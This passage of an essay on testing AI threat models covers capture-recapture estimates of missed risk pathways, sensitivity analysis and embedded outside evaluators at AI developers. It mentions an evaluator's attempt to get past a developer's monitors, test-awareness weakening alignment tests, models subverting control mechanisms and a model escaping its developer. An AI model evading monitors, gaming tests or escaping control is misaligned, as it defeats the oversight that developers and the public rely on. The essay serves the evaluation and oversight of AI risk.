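This calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a pathway the first team found than one it missed. That is unlikely to be true of two teams that have read the same papers and worked at the same companies. If their shared beliefs raise the overlap from 10 to 14, the estimated total falls to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21, which is how many pathways the teams have found between them. Their list now looks complete, but both teams may have missed the same pathways for the same reason. A large overlap can mean that the teams have found nearly everything or that they think alike, and the formula gives the same estimate in both cases.

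Software inspectors have this problem too when they use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, explain that software development doesn't fully satisfy the method's assumptions, so the estimates are too low. They corrected for this with a factor based on experience, which improved the estimate in their experiment. To calculate such a factor, AI evaluators would need old lists and records of later discoveries, and they have very little of either. Even in software, few studies had compared the method's predictions with the actual number of remaining defects, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001).

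A team that starts from a different view of the world might add much more than a third team with the same background. For example, *Beyond Misuse*, an article on political violence, argues that AI could create the conditions for violence whether or not the attackers use it. People may lose their jobs to AI, feel that it has taken the meaning out of their lives, or see it as a threat to humanity. Someone who bombs a data centre for one of these reasons needs no help from a model, so no capability test would measure this pathway. A team of virologists and hackers would probably not have listed it.

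The teams still have to look for the same kinds of threat. If one covers only biology and the other only cyberattack, they might share a single pathway, and the formula would give an absurd total of 300. They also have to agree on what counts as the same pathway. "A model copies itself to a rented server" and "a model escapes from its developer" could be one entry or two. If a referee in the first example matched 12 pairs of entries instead of 10, the estimated total would fall from 30 to 25, and the estimated number of pathways both teams missed would fall from five to two.

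The method also counts every pathway equally, so the five missing ones could be trivial or could include the worst one. A small overlap is a good reason to keep looking for pathways, but a large overlap is a much weaker reason to stop.

### Varying the attacker and the bottleneck

When evaluators can't establish which threat model is right, they can check whether the choice would change their decision. To do this, they build a simple quantitative model of the risk and vary the attacker or the bottleneck.

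The water utilities again provide an example, here with invented numbers. A decision-maker will require safeguards if an AI model would add more than one successful attack a year. Among insiders who try, 6% succeed without the model and 10% succeed with it. Each year, 1,000 outsiders also try. Those who get into the network succeed at the same rates as insiders, but only 1% get in. The evaluators don't know whether 10 or 50 insiders try each year. They also don't know whether the model would help outsiders break in, which might raise that 1% to 5%.

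| Extra successful attacks a year | Model doesn't help outsiders break in | Model helps outsiders break in |
|---|---|---|
| 50 insiders try | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| 10 insiders try | 0.8 | 4.8 |

In the top left cell, insiders account for 50 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 2 of the extra attacks and outsiders for 1,000 × 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.4. If the model also helps outsiders break in, they account for 1,000 × (0.05 × 0.10 − 0.01 × 0.06) = 4.4 extra attacks.

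Only one of the four combinations falls below the decision-maker's limit. If the model helps outsiders break in, safeguards are justified however many insiders there are. The evaluators should therefore first test whether the model helps outsiders break in, which they can do on a practice network, and try to count disgruntled employees only if it doesn't.

This works only if the true values lie within the ranges that the evaluators tried, which they chose by judgement. The number of attackers is especially uncertain, as it was in Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons. Evaluators also can't vary the assumptions about an attacker whom nobody included in the quantitative model.

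Researchers can also model the tests themselves. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and ask how thoroughly evaluators test each part of it. If the coverage is even, the chance that the tests have detected a model crossing a threshold is

1 − e<sup>−rd</sup>

where d is how far the model has gone past the threshold and r is how sensitive the tests are in that range. For a model one unit past the threshold, the chance is about 86% if r is 2 and about 39% if r is 0.5. Poor coverage therefore delays the warning, and a danger that nobody tests for has an r of zero, so the warning never comes. But Bova and colleagues deliberately leave open which capabilities the tests cover. Their model is useful for deciding how much to test, and much less useful for choosing between insiders and outsiders.

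### Outside reviewers

Outsiders may question assumptions that a company's own staff have stopped noticing. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the concern that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests. Anthropic also sent METR a revised version of the report for review.

METR's October 2026 review covered the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could look for weak arguments and use their general knowledge to suggest missing pathways, but they couldn't check how the company's systems behaved.

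An embedded assessment gives outsiders that chance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, defines this as an assessment in which independent evaluators get access like an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

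The first such assessment was METR's attempt to get past Anthropic's monitors in March 2026, described earlier. One person spent three weeks on it and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. The attempt tested whether the monitors would notice a misbehaving model, which much of Anthropic's safety argument assumes. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

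Access has improved since then. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. It also reports that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. But Anthropic's redactions still limit what readers can check in METR's November assessment of automated research. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

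Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. The researchers accept that this would take up staff time and put trade secrets at risk. They suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

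OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors aligned and under control. Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

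Better access doesn't guarantee a better threat model. Apollo's team will look for one kind of danger, and Charnock and colleagues' minimum programme covers monitoring, security controls and alignment, all for AI that developers use internally. Charnock and colleagues recommend extending the assessments to other areas so that evaluators find more "unknown unknowns". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This is a good way to test those claims, but they don't cover dangers the developer hasn't imagined.

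Anthropic's Claim 7 is an exception because it is about the list itself. Reviewers could test it by writing down their own pathways before they read Anthropic's eight, then comparing the lists as in the capture-recapture example. Reviewers from several organisations would make the comparison more informative. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls on companies to embed evaluators with differing viewpoints and let them publish where their conclusions differ.

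### Objections to testing threat models

A sceptic could say that catastrophes without precedent provide too little data to test threat models. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI-enabled pandemic. If the annual chance had been constant, that record would rule out only chances above about 53% with 95% confidence. Even a terrifying annual chance of 5% would result in four years without such a pandemic about 81% of the time.

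Evaluators can get much more data about the separate steps, because novices attempt laboratory work, criminals break into companies, and models misbehave in tests often enough for researchers to count. How many people would attempt a catastrophic attack remains mostly guesswork. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same done for the most severe AI risks. To set prices, insurers have to estimate the likelihood and the damage, and large disagreements between them would suggest where more research is needed. Pricing wouldn't test those estimates, though, since every insurer could be wrong about an attack that never happens.

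Duhem's problem also applies here, because a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Evaluators can narrow down the possibilities by investigating the assumptions separately. Researchers did this when they went back to the notebooks from the wet-lab trial and separated bad plans from a lack of hands-on skill. Evaluators can also say before a test which assumption they would give up if the prediction failed, which makes it harder to keep the threat model by blaming the equipment every time.

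Searching widely for threat pathways costs money, and a successful search may give somebody a dangerous idea. The cost is probably the easier problem, because two teams can list pathways for far less than an eight-week laboratory trial costs. Companies also have a selfish reason to pay. Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to the heavy-handed regulation they want to avoid.

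Evaluators can limit the danger by keeping the pathways secret. A capture-recapture estimate needs only the length of each list and the size of the overlap, so one trusted person could compare the lists and the teams could publish just those three numbers. But secrecy makes it harder to find people who think differently. If everyone on both teams needs a security clearance, they may have had similar careers, and their lists will probably overlap too much. The organisers could instead invite people without clearances to submit pathways without seeing anyone else's.
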